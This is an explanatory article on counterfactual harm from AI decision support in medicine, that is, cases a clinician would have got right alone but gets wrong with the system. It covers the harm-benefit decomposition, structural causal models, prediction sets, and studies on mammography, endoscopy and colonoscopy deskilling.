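# Counterfactual harm from decision support systems: when a person who would have been right alone is misled

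## How a system can raise accuracy and still turn right decisions wrong

A decision support system is software that helps a person decide a case but leaves the decision to them. Some systems mark suspicious regions on a mammogram, and others propose a diagnosis from a photograph of a rash. The usual way to judge such a system is to compare the average accuracy of people who use it with that of people who work alone. Average accuracy can be higher with the system even though some decisions are worse, because a wrong suggestion can lead a person to abandon a correct answer. Counterfactual harm occurs when a person is wrong with the system but would have been right without it. "Counterfactual" refers to the decision the person would have made alone.

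The same program can help radiologists read some mammograms and mislead them on others. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan and his colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone and later with AI ratings. The researchers had shifted 30% of the ratings by one category without telling the radiologists. When a shifted rating appeared only after the radiologists' own first reading, they abandoned a correct reading for the wrong rating in 61 of 180 cases. This fell to 31 of 180 when the program also displayed a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the image behind its rating. On the mammograms with unaltered ratings, the same radiologists' accuracy rose from 86.2% alone to 90.1% with ratings and heatmaps. The researchers planted far more errors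 than a deployed system would make, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often radiologists are misled in a clinic.

Automation bias is part of the reason a system can turn right decisions wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines it as a tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. But counterfactual harm can also occur without automation bias, because a person can weigh a suggestion carefully, find it convincing, and get a case wrong that they would have got right alone.

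### Four groups of cases

The unaided decision is the one a person makes, or would make, without the system, and the aided decision is the one with it. If every decision is either right or wrong, each case falls into one of four groups.

| | Aided decision right | Aided decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Unaided decision right** | right both times | harmed |
| **Unaided decision wrong** | rescued | wrong both times |

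Write H for the harm rate, the share of all cases that are harmed, and R for the rescue rate. The unaided decision is right in the top row of the table and the aided decision is right in the left column, so

unaided accuracy = share right both times + H

aided accuracy = share right both times + R

Subtracting one line from the other removes the cases that are right both times:

**accuracy gain = R − H**

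Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) prove a more general version in *Counterfactual harm*, where outcomes can vary in how good or bad they are. They call the rescue term "benefit".

Now suppose a person gets 800 of 1,000 cases right alone. With system A she keeps all 800 and gets 80 more. With system B she gets 120 new cases right and loses 40 of the 800. Both systems bring her to 880, a gain of 8 percentage points, and an evaluation that records only the averages cannot tell them apart. (Those two averages are in fact compatible with any number of harmed cases from 0 to 120.)

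System B can arise when a person simply adopts whatever an ordinary program suggests. For example, the program might be right on 880 of the cases by itself, with 120 errors that consist of 80 cases she would also have got wrong and 40 she would have got right. Deferring every time raises her accuracy to the program's level but makes her wrong in those 40 cases. To get system A's result from the same program, she would have to keep her own answer in exactly those 40 cases and also forgo 40 of the rescues.

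Some studies record both decisions and publish enough data to fill in the table. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 doctors diagnose 100 ear images without AI, and again three months later with AI predictions. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed 1,034 pairs of decisions about videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can precede cancer.

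| | Right both times | Rescued | Harmed | Wrong both times | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 12.0% | 8.0 |
| System B | 76.0% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 8.0 |
| Yi and colleagues | 60.5% | 29.5% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 26.0 |
| Roser and colleagues | 65.7% | 8.8% | 3.0% | 22.5% | 5.8 |

The two studies have similar harm rates but very different gains. In the ear study, the most experienced group, three otology professors, had the smallest gain and the highest harm rate. Their accuracy rose by 11 percentage points, with 16% of their cases rescued and 5% harmed. The senior residents' accuracy rose by 28.8 points, with 31% rescued and 2.2% harmed. Three professors and 15 harmed cases are too few to support much of a conclusion about this difference.

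A designer can set separate targets for rescue and harm because they are separate quantities. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) and *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) do this for systems that work with a person to revise a list of candidate answers. The system should have a high probability of keeping the true answer if the person's own list contains it, and a high probability of adding it if the list doesn't.

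### First, do no harm

The reason for singling out the harmed cases is the old medical principle "first, do no harm," which ranks a doctor's duty not to injure above the duty to benefit. Applying the principle requires a definition of harm. The definition most widely accepted among philosophers is the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an act harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had the act not taken place. Some philosophers reject this account because it has strange implications in certain cases, but most of the statistical work starts from it.

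Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is the same, but they say doctors favour treatment 1 because everyone who would have survived untreated also survives with it. With treatment 2, 10% of all patients die who would have survived untreated. The arithmetic is the same as for systems A and B. Both treatments raise survival by 30 points, but treatment 1 rescues 30% of patients and harms none, while treatment 2 rescues 40% and harms 10%.

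The 10% figure is based on the assumption that the fatal reaction is as common among patients who would have recovered as among those who would have died. If it struck only patients who would have died anyway, treatment 2 would still have an 80% survival rate but would harm no one, at least when survival is all that counts.

Most of the early work on counterfactual harm in machine learning dealt with programs that make decisions by themselves. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) applies the idea to programs that advise a human decision maker. By its definition, a system harms someone if the decision maker would have made a better decision about that person without it. The person harmed is usually the patient or the suspect, and a wrong answer by the decision maker is used as a proxy for that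 person's loss.

### Why no case shows both decisions

A radiologist's decisions with and without a suggestion never take place under identical conditions. Once she has seen the suggestion, she cannot read the image as if she hadn't. If she reads the image alone first, she already knows it when she reads it again with the suggestion. A gap of several weeks weakens her memory of the image, but she may also become more skilled in that time, or be more tired on the day of the second reading.

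In the ear study, the AI agreed with the doctor's first, correct diagnosis in 33 of the 46 harmed cases, and the doctor changed it anyway. The AI can hardly have misled the doctors in those cases, and Yi and colleagues attribute the changes to variation in a doctor's own judgement over three months. Counting only the 13 cases in which the AI contradicted a correct diagnosis would lower the harm rate from 3.5% to 1.0%. Doctors might also have made some of the 384 corrections on a second look without any AI.

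In 11 of the 31 harmed cases in the study of Barrett's oesophagus, the advice was also correct. Roser and colleagues attribute these cases to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to trust a program's advice. They therefore treat a switch from a right answer to a wrong one, despite correct advice, as a reaction to the system, whereas the other team treats it as noise. A single pair of readings cannot show which team is right.

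The quality of the advice therefore does not determine which group a case falls into. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers interpreted the same 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers that the tool missed. But they correctly cleared 39% of the healthy images that the tool wrongly flagged, up from 21% alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these images, on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm alone but only two did with three wrong prompts on the screen. The readers may have found the prompts easy to dismiss, or they may have been more cautious about raising false alarms the second time.

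Averages can still prove that some harm occurred. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists the same chest X-rays with and without invented AI results. On four cancers labeled normal in the invented results, the radiologists missed 2.7% alone and between 20.7% and 33.0% with the results, depending on how these were presented. Ordinary variation between readers would change some answers in each direction and leave the miss rate roughly the same. By the identity above, the harm rate on those images exceeded the rescue rate by at least 18 points. The evidence is thin, with five readers and four images, but the same reasoning applies to any group of cases in which accuracy falls.

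A rise in average accuracy does not show whether a system turned some right decisions wrong, however large the study. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 105,934 women. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with the standard procedure, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. This is good evidence that the support helps on average. But each woman went through only one of the two procedures, so the 6.7-point difference in sensitivity is a net figure, and the trial cannot show whether AI-supported screening missed some cancers that the standard procedure would have caught.

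### From "what happens if" to "what would have happened"

Saying what would have happened requires an account of how decisions are made. A structural causal model gives this account as a set of equations, each of which computes a variable from its causes. Influences that the model does not spell out enter as background factors, such as how a disease happens to appear in this patient, or the reader's training and tiredness. Once these factors have values, the equations determine every other variable.

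In the model that Straitouri and colleagues use, background factors determine each case's visible features and true answer. The system computes its output from the features. The person's answer depends on the case, the system's output, and other background factors that represent her individual characteristics.

An intervention sets one variable directly and leaves the other equations unchanged, which here means switching the system on or off. "What happens if readers use the system?" is a question about an intervention. A randomised trial can answer it by switching the system on, letting the background factors vary as they do in the population, and counting the right answers. "What would this reader have said about this image without the system?" is a counterfactual question. Answering it requires working out which background factors could have led to what she did say, holding them fixed,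 switching the system off, and computing her answer again. The "ladder of causation", a ranking of causal questions associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, places counterfactual questions on its third and highest level, above questions about interventions.

A toy model illustrates the difference. Suppose a single number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, represents everything about the case and the reader. Alone, the reader is right whenever the number is above 20, which is 80% of the time. With system A, she is right whenever the number is above 12, so her accuracy rises to 88% and no case goes from right to wrong.

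For system B, suppose instead that she is right with the system whenever the number lies between 8 and 96. Her accuracy is again 88%. But in the 4% of cases where the number is above 96, she is wrong with the system when she would have been right alone, while in the 12% where it is between 8 and 20, the system corrects her mistake. Even a trial that measured both averages perfectly could give no reason to prefer one set of equations to the other, although further assumptions about how people respond to the system can narrow the possibilities.

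### A single suggestion or a list of candidates

Many systems give a single suggestion. The program in the ear study named a diagnosis without a confidence score, and the invented results in the chest X-ray study read "normal" or "abnormal". The person can reject the suggestion, so it does harm only if it changes her mind.

Other systems give a prediction set, a short list of candidate answers. Google has developed such a tool for skin conditions, and Straitouri and colleagues cite a study in which physicians and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. In the systems that Straitouri and colleagues analyse, the person must choose an answer from the list, so that she no longer needs a good sense of when to trust the program.

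The list comes from a classifier, a program that gives each possible answer a score between 0 and 1. The list always includes the top answer, plus any other answer that scores at least 1 − λ, where λ is a threshold that the designer sets. Suppose the classifier scores a blurred photograph 0.55 for dog, 0.30 for cat and 0.10 for bear. With λ = 0.75, the cut-off is 0.25, so the list contains dog and cat. If the animal is a cat and the person would have said "bear", the list rules out her mistake and may lead her to the right answer. If the animal is a bear and she would have recognised it, she can no longer give the right answer, even if she is sure of it.

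Raising λ to 0.95 lowers the cut-off to 0.05 and puts "bear" back on the list. At λ = 1 every answer is on the list, so she decides alone and the system can do no harm. At λ = 0 only "dog" remains, so she is like the person who adopts every suggestion, and she is harmed whenever the classifier gets wrong a case she would have got right. Straitouri and colleagues tested the values in between on noisy photographs with several classifiers, and found some harm at every value of λ below 1.

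## How counterfactual harm is defined in a structural causal model

Claiming that a system harmed someone means comparing two decisions, only one of which took place. Richens and colleagues wrote this comparison as a formula for any action that affects a person, such as prescribing a drug or placing a bet. Straitouri and colleagues adapted the formula to people who choose from prediction sets. The two definitions give the same harm rate, but each treats as actual the decision that the other treats as hypothetical, so they can give different results for a single case.

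Both use a structural causal model. In its standard form, each observable variable has its own background factor. These factors are independent of one another and are the only source of chance, so the probability of an event is the total probability of the background values that lead to it.

The same background values also determine what would happen under an intervention, so the model can assign a probability to a pair of results that nobody could observe together, such as "this patient dies with the drug and recovers without it". To find this probability, the analyst computes the patient's outcome with and without the drug for each possible combination of background values, then adds up the probabilities of the combinations that give death with the drug and recovery without it.

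### Harm and benefit of an action

The definition that Richens and colleagues propose has five ingredients. The last column of the table applies them to decision support.

| Ingredient | Meaning | Drug | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action a | what the agent did | gave the drug | switched the system on |
| Default action ā | the alternative for comparison | gave no treatment | left the system off |
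| Context x | relevant facts that the action cannot change | medical history | the image and its true diagnosis |
| Outcome o | what followed | recovery or death | a right or wrong decision |
| Utility | how good the result is for the person affected | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |

The utility reflects the preferences of the person affected. An agent who has other aims, or doesn't know those preferences, can still cause harm. The analyst has to choose the default action, and that choice can determine whether another action counts as harmful.

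The harm of action a, given the context x and the outcome o, is

**h(a, x, o) = sum over o′ of P(O_ā = o′ | a, x, o) × max{0, utility(ā, x, o′) − utility(a, x, o)}**

Here O_ā is the outcome that the default action would have produced, and o′ runs over its possible values. For outcomes on a continuous scale, an integral replaces the sum. The benefit, b(a, x, o), has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. (Richens and colleagues write Y for the outcome and U for the utility, letters that Straitouri and colleagues use for other things.)

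To compute the harm, the analyst takes each combination of background values that could have led to outcome o after action a in context x. The analyst then replaces a with the default action and recomputes the outcome. If the person would have been better off with the default, the difference in utility counts as harm; otherwise, the combination counts as zero. The harm is the average of these amounts, weighted by the probability of each combination given x, a and o.

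Without the maximum, gains would cancel losses in this average. Richens and colleagues describe an investor, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to manage her money. Her return follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Suppose the assistant doubles her stake, and the default is to leave it alone. Doubling gains her another $150 if she would have earned $150, and costs her another $50 if she would have lost $50. The average change is a gain of $100, which hides the harm in the roughly 16% of cases where Alice would have lost money and the assistant doubles her loss. Counting every gain as zero gives an expected harm of $8.33, and the expected benefit is $108.33.

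Harm in this sense differs from risk. The assistant could also cancel the investment and return $80, which would remove all uncertainty. Cancelling has an expected harm of about $51, much higher than doubling, because Alice would often have earned more than $80. A trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does has no expected harm, although it leaves her return as uncertain as before.

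The maximum does not separate the good and bad effects within a single outcome. If a drug causes nausea but saves a patient who would otherwise have died, the utility combines both effects. The patient is better off on balance, so the formula gives zero harm.

### Why the difference in utility equals benefit minus harm

To calculate the harm of an action before taking it, the analyst averages h over the outcomes that the action might have. The expected benefit is the same average for b. Richens and colleagues prove that, in any context,

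**expected utility of a − expected utility of ā = expected benefit of a − expected harm of a**

For the proof, take one combination of background values at a time. Let d be the person's utility with the action minus their utility with the default. The benefit for that combination is max{0, d} and the harm is max{0, −d}. If d is positive, the benefit is d and the harm is zero. If d is negative, the benefit is zero and the harm is −d. Either way, the benefit minus the harm is d. Averaging over all combinations gives

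expected benefit − expected harm = average of d

The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so the right-hand side is the expected utility with the action minus the expected utility with the default.

This last step needs an assumption, because nobody observes what utility the default would have produced in cases where the agent actually took the action. Richens and colleagues replace it with the average utility that the default produces in the same context, assuming that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. The assumption would fail in a hospital where staff switch the system on mainly for images that look difficult and don't record why. Unaided decisions on the easier images would then overstate how well the doctors would have done alone on the difficult ones. Randomly assigning images to be judged with or without the system removes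 this problem.

If a right decision has a utility of 1 and a wrong one has a utility of 0, the theorem reduces to accuracy gain = R − H.

A trial with two separate groups can estimate the left side of the theorem, but not the individual terms on the right. If harm and benefit rise by the same amount, the left side stays the same, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent to the change. Richens and colleagues therefore also propose objectives that penalise harm separately.

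### Two treatments with the same survival rate

The example of the two treatments shows the whole calculation. Treatment 1 either cures a patient or does nothing, while treatment 2 either cures or kills. Richens and colleagues model this with three background factors:

- Half of the patients are robust, which means that they recover without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1.
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2.

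The three factors are independent of one another, and together they settle what happens to a patient:

untreated: recovers if robust

treatment 1: recovers if robust or not resistant

treatment 2: recovers if not allergic

There are eight types of patient, and multiplying the probabilities gives the share of each.

| Robust | Resistant to 1 | Allergic to 2 | Share | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
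|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 24% | lives | lives | lives |
| yes | no | yes | 6% | lives | lives | dies |
| yes | yes | no | 16% | lives | lives | lives |
| yes | yes | yes | 4% | lives | lives | dies |
| no | no | no | 24% | dies | lives | lives |
| no | no | yes | 6% | dies | lives | dies |
| no | yes | no | 16% | dies | dies | lives |
| no | yes | yes | 4% | dies | dies | dies |

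With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. No type of patient would survive untreated but die with treatment 1, so treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. Two types, making up 6% and 4% of patients, would survive untreated but die with treatment 2, so treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1. The expected benefit is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. The theorem holds for both treatments, since 0.3 − 0 and 0.4 − 0.1 both equal the 0.3 rise in survival.

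The formula also applies to a single patient whose outcome is known. A patient who dies after treatment 1 must have been resistant and not robust, and would have died anyway, so the harm is 0. A patient who dies after treatment 2 must have been allergic. Because the allergy is equally common among robust and non-robust patients, the chance that this patient would have recovered untreated is still one half, and the harm is 0.5. The 0.5 reflects uncertainty about whether the patient was robust, since treatment 2 either killed someone who would have lived or it didn't. Since 20% of patients die after treatment 2, its average harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

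If all allergic patients were robust, rather than half, treatment 2 would have the same survival rate but an expected harm of 0.2 and an expected benefit of 0.5.

### When an action works through more than one path

When an action affects a person by several routes, the formula sometimes gives an answer that most people would reject. In one example that Richens and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. If Alice had done nothing, Bob would still have lost his clubs, so the formula gives zero harm, even though it seems clear that Alice harmed him.

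Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a path-specific version of the definition. The analyst imagines that Alice had acted differently but holds Eve's behaviour as it actually was, so Eve still steals nothing. Bob then keeps his clubs, which means Alice's theft harmed him by their full value. This is the direct harm, while the original formula gives the total harm.

An analyst cannot tell from the equations whether direct or total harm is relevant. In one story, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2 from him. In another, Alice kills Bob painlessly, which prevents Eve from torturing him to death. The equations are the same in both stories, but Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the killing because these match their intuitions. The analyst therefore has to make a moral judgement about the case before starting the calculation.

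Decision support can raise the same problem. Suppose a system wrongly reports a scan as clear, and a radiologist misses a cancer she would have flagged alone. Suppose also that a review panel would have overruled her flag. The system made her decision worse without changing what happened to the patient. Whether this counts as harm depends on whether the outcome in the model is the radiologist's decision or the patient's health.

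### A model of a person who chooses from a list

The model that Straitouri and colleagues use has four equations:

features: X = f_X(V)

true answer: Y = f_Y(V)

prediction set: C_Λ(X) = f_C(Λ, X)

decision: Ŷ = f_Ŷ(U, V, C_Λ(X))

The background variable V stands for the process that generates the case, U for the person's characteristics, and Λ for the threshold the designer sets. The designer knows the function f_C, because it is the rule that turns the classifier's scores into a list. The other functions are unknown.

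The model is based on the one in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), which computes both the features and the true answer from V. This allows for causation in either direction. The features may cause the answer, as when exposure to a chemical causes a disease, or the answer may cause the features, as when the animal in a photograph determines the pixels. Computing the answer from the features would be simpler, but it would fit only the first kind of case.

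The person's decision also depends directly on V, so she can respond to things the classifier's features leave out. For example, a doctor might notice how a patient walks into the room, while the classifier has only a photograph of the rash.

U, V and Λ are independent of one another, so who decides a case is unrelated to what kind of case it is. This assumption would fail if a department sent its hardest images to its best readers. Independence also means that changing the threshold does not change the mix of people and cases.

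The threshold influences the decision only through the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez conclude that if two thresholds produce the same list for a case, the person would give the same answer under both, with "everything else fixed". The function f_Ŷ has no randomness of its own, so "everything else" must include whatever makes a person answer differently on different days, as well as stable traits such as training. All of these must be part of U or V.

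The model also leaves out any effect of merely knowing that a system is there. At a threshold slightly below 1, the list for a difficult image may still contain every answer, and in the model the person then decides exactly as she would alone. If she becomes less careful because she believes a program has checked the image, the model misses the resulting errors.

Apart from these restrictions, the model is very flexible. Straitouri and colleagues note that some choice of functions and background distributions can always reproduce the observed features, answers and decisions.

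### Harm from a prediction set

In this model the threshold is 1 unless someone intervenes, so people normally decide alone. Write Ŷ_1 for the unaided decision and Ŷ_λ for the decision with threshold λ. Suppose the person, deciding alone, gave the answer ŷ to a case with features x and true answer y. Straitouri and colleagues define the counterfactual harm that the system would have caused as

**h_λ(x, y, ŷ) = E[ max{0, 1{ŷ = y} − 1{Ŷ_λ = y}} | X = x, Y = y, Ŷ_1 = ŷ ]**

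The expression 1{ŷ = y} equals 1 if the unaided answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and 1{Ŷ_λ = y} does the same for the aided answer. E is the average over the background values compatible with what the person did alone. If she was wrong alone, the harm is zero, because a wrong answer cannot get worse under right/wrong scoring. If she was right alone, the harm is the probability that she would have been wrong with the system.

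For the blurred photograph, the classifier's list at λ = 0.75 contains only dog and cat. If the animal is a bear and the person recognised it alone, the harm is 1. If the animal is a cat and she recognised it alone, the right answer is still on the list, and the harm is the probability that the shorter list would have led her to switch to "dog". That probability depends on the unknown function f_Ŷ, and the definition by itself allows any value from 0 to 1.

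A system can therefore harm a person either by removing the right answer from the list or by leading her away from it while it is still there. A designer can count the first kind of harm using only the person's unaided answers, the true answers and the lists, but counting the second kind also requires evidence or assumptions about how people respond to lists. The harm rate at threshold λ, H(λ), is the average of h_λ over all people and cases.

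### Starting from the aided or the unaided decision

Straitouri and colleagues reverse the order of the comparison. Richens and colleagues begin with an action that the agent took and its observed outcome. Applied to prediction sets, this means a decision that someone made with the system, and the counterfactual is what she would have decided alone. In the notation of the model, their definition becomes

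**E[ max{0, 1{Ŷ_1 = y} − 1{ŷ = y}} | X = x, Y = y, Ŷ_λ = ŷ ]**

where ŷ is now the aided decision. This harm is zero whenever the aided decision was right. If it was wrong, the harm is the probability that the person would have been right alone.

Despite the reversal, the two averages are equal. Both come from the probability that a person is right unaided and wrong aided, which can be split into two factors in either order:

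P(wrong aided) × P(right unaided, given wrong aided)

= P(right unaided and wrong aided)

= P(right unaided) × P(wrong aided, given right unaided)

With System B, a person gets 40 of the 800 cases wrong that she would have gotten right alone, and she makes 120 errors in 1,000 cases overall. The figures below follow if the analyst knows nothing else about each case. The first line is the average under the definition that starts from the aided decision, and the last line is the average under the definition that starts from the unaided decision.

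| | Start from the aided decision | Start from the unaided decision |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | decision with the system | decision alone |
| Counterfactual | decision alone | decision with the system |
| Cases with harm above zero | 120 aided errors | 800 right unaided decisions |
| Harm in each of these cases | 40/120, or about 0.33 | 40/800 = 0.05 |
| Average over all 1,000 cases | 0.04 | 0.04 |

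The same two calculations apply to Treatment 2. Of 1,000 patients treated, 200 die, and half of those would have lived without treatment. Of the 500 who would live untreated, a fifth are allergic and would die if treated. Both calculations give 100 patients, or 0.1 of the total.

The averages agree only if both calculations use the same model and the same mix of people and cases. Within the model, this is guaranteed because the threshold is independent of U and V. In practice, a hospital might compare aided decisions on this year's images with unaided decisions on older, easier ones, and the two averages could then differ. The result also extends beyond right/wrong scoring. If some errors are worse than others, both averages equal the expected loss from cases in which the unaided decision would have been better.

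The figures for a single case have different practical uses. Suppose a doctor misses a tumour while using system B, and the hospital wants to know whether the system was to blame. Because the decision was aided, the hospital needs the probability that the error would not have occurred without the system, given that the system was on and the error did occur. Causal theorists call this the probability of necessity. Here it is about 0.33, so the error would probably have happened anyway. A designer with an archive of unaided decisions would instead want to know how likely the system is to spoil a decision that was right. This is called the probability of sufficiency, and here it is 0.05.

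Straitouri and colleagues argue that their definition is more practical because a designer can use it to estimate a system's harm without deploying the system. They say the definition of Richens and colleagues would require deployment, which might hurt people. Not needing deployment is an advantage for judging single cases from an archive. The argument is weaker for the harm rate, because the two averages are equal and any method that estimates one also estimates the other.

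Straitouri and colleagues can estimate the harm rate from unaided decisions because people must choose from the list and because the researchers make an assumption about how people respond to shorter lists. Reversing the comparison would not be enough for a program that gives a single suggestion the person may reject, because a doctor's unaided diagnoses don't show which of them she would give up if the program disagreed. The designer of such a program needs some aided decisions under either definition, but can collect them from doctors who read stored images, without affecting any patient's treatment.

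## Choosing the baseline, the loss and the rate

Two analysts can apply the harm formula to the same decisions and report different harm rates because they must each choose the baseline, the loss and which effects of the system count. They must also decide whether to divide the harmed cases by all cases or only by those the person would have got right alone.

### The person alone, current practice or the previous version

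Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the baseline for a medicine and standard clinical policy as the baseline for a negligent decision. The choice of baseline can determine whether a treatment counts as harmful. In their example, treatment 1 harms nobody when the baseline is no treatment. When the baseline is treatment 2, it harms the 16% of patients who die with treatment 1 but would have lived with treatment 2.

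For decision support, the usual baseline is the same person deciding alone. This baseline isolates the system's effect on the person, so it is suited to testing whether the system misled them. But the person may never work alone in practice. In the Swedish mammography trial with 105,934 women, the standard procedure was double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

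Suppose that a radiologist misses a cancer both alone and with the system, but a second reader would have caught it. There is no harm if the baseline is the radiologist alone, but the patient is harmed if the baseline is double reading. A health service that wants to replace second readers should use double reading as its baseline, because that is what patients would lose. The resulting harm rate combines the effect of the advice with the effect of removing the second reader, so it can't show which of the two caused a given error.

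The previous version of the system is the natural baseline for an update. Doctors who have worked with a program for years want to know which cases they now get right but will get wrong with the new version. However, a low harm rate against the previous version does not show that the new version is safe compared with no system, particularly after many updates.

### When long use changes what "alone" means

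If people lose skill by relying on a system, "the person alone" could mean the person before she started using it or the person now, working without it. The best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

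Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced a program for marking suspected polyps. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the program was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without the program in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

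| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without the program, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without the program, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With the program | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without the program fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The program appears to add 2.9 points when the baseline is the same doctors' current unaided work, and to subtract 3.1 when it is their earlier unaided work. Both differences could be due to chance, but they show how the baseline can reverse the sign of the result. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the control groups in randomised trials may also have lost skill, which would make the programs look more helpful than they are.

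A doctor deciding whether to switch the program on for the next patient should compare it with her current skill, but a hospital deciding whether to buy it should compare it with her skill before she started using it. The hospital should also count patients she examines with the program off, because a loss of skill would harm them too, and a harm rate calculated only from aided decisions would leave them out. The model that Straitouri and colleagues use can't represent harm from lost skill, since it assumes that a person's characteristics are independent of the system's settings.

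The Polish study is weak evidence that the program caused the fall. It had no comparison centres without the program, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from waiting lists. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient, but the researchers had no data on inspection time. The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7%, fell by 12.1 points, which could partly be regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

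Later evidence suggests that a large loss of skill is less likely. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of a detection program. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used the program and 27.2% after its removal. Their odds of finding one were 7% lower after the removal, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A loss as large as the 31% fall in odds estimated in the Polish study therefore seems unlikely in the Norwegian group, although a smaller one is possible, and these figures would not show a reduced ability to find polyps under 5 mm.

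*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline in unaided detection over three years in 4,712 matched patients at a single centre. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the program.

A much larger American study avoids the problem of control groups that may have lost skill. According to Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 veterans' facilities that received an AI program, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. Any loss of skill at the facilities with the program was evidently too small to cancel its benefit. The study does not show how well doctors at those facilities would now do without the program.

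These studies make a large loss of skill look unlikely in colonoscopy, though they don't rule out a smaller one. A hospital can prepare by recording unaided performance before it introduces a system and testing it regularly afterwards. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend separate audits of performance with and without AI, and regular practice with the system off. They prefer the term "skill reallocation", because doctors who search less for polyps may put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the system is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as hypothesis-generating.

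### A wrong answer or a worse outcome

Right/wrong scoring is the simplest loss and requires only the decisions and the true answers. But patients care about their health, which may change little when the doctor's answer changes.

Colonoscopy illustrates the gap between correct answers and better health. Doctors with higher adenoma detection rates have fewer patients who later develop or die of bowel cancer. However, the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that many of the additional adenomas found with detection programs are tiny, and that no randomised trial has yet shown a reduction in cancer cases or deaths. The programs also lead doctors to remove roughly 11–39% more polyps that are not precancerous. If the loss is a wrong answer, a patient counts as rescued when the doctor finds a tiny adenoma only because of the program, even though the patient's health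 may not benefit. A patient who has a harmless polyp removed undergoes an unnecessary procedure that carries some risk.

An analyst who uses health as the loss may have to wait years for results, and must separate the effect of the decision from the effects of later treatment. A compromise is to score whether the answers are correct, but give some errors more weight than others. Suppose that all 40 cases harmed by system B are missed cancers, and all 120 rescued cases are false alarms that the system prevented. If the two errors count equally, the system prevents 80 more errors than it causes. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the harm is 400 units and the benefit is 120, so patients are worse off. The system does more harm than good whenever a missed cancer counts for more than three false alarms.

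When some errors are weighted more heavily than others, a system can cause harm even if the person would also have been wrong alone. A doctor who decides alone might mistake a melanoma for a less dangerous skin cancer and order a biopsy. With the system, she might call it a harmless mole and send the patient home. Right/wrong scoring gives zero harm because both answers are wrong, but the second is much worse for the patient.

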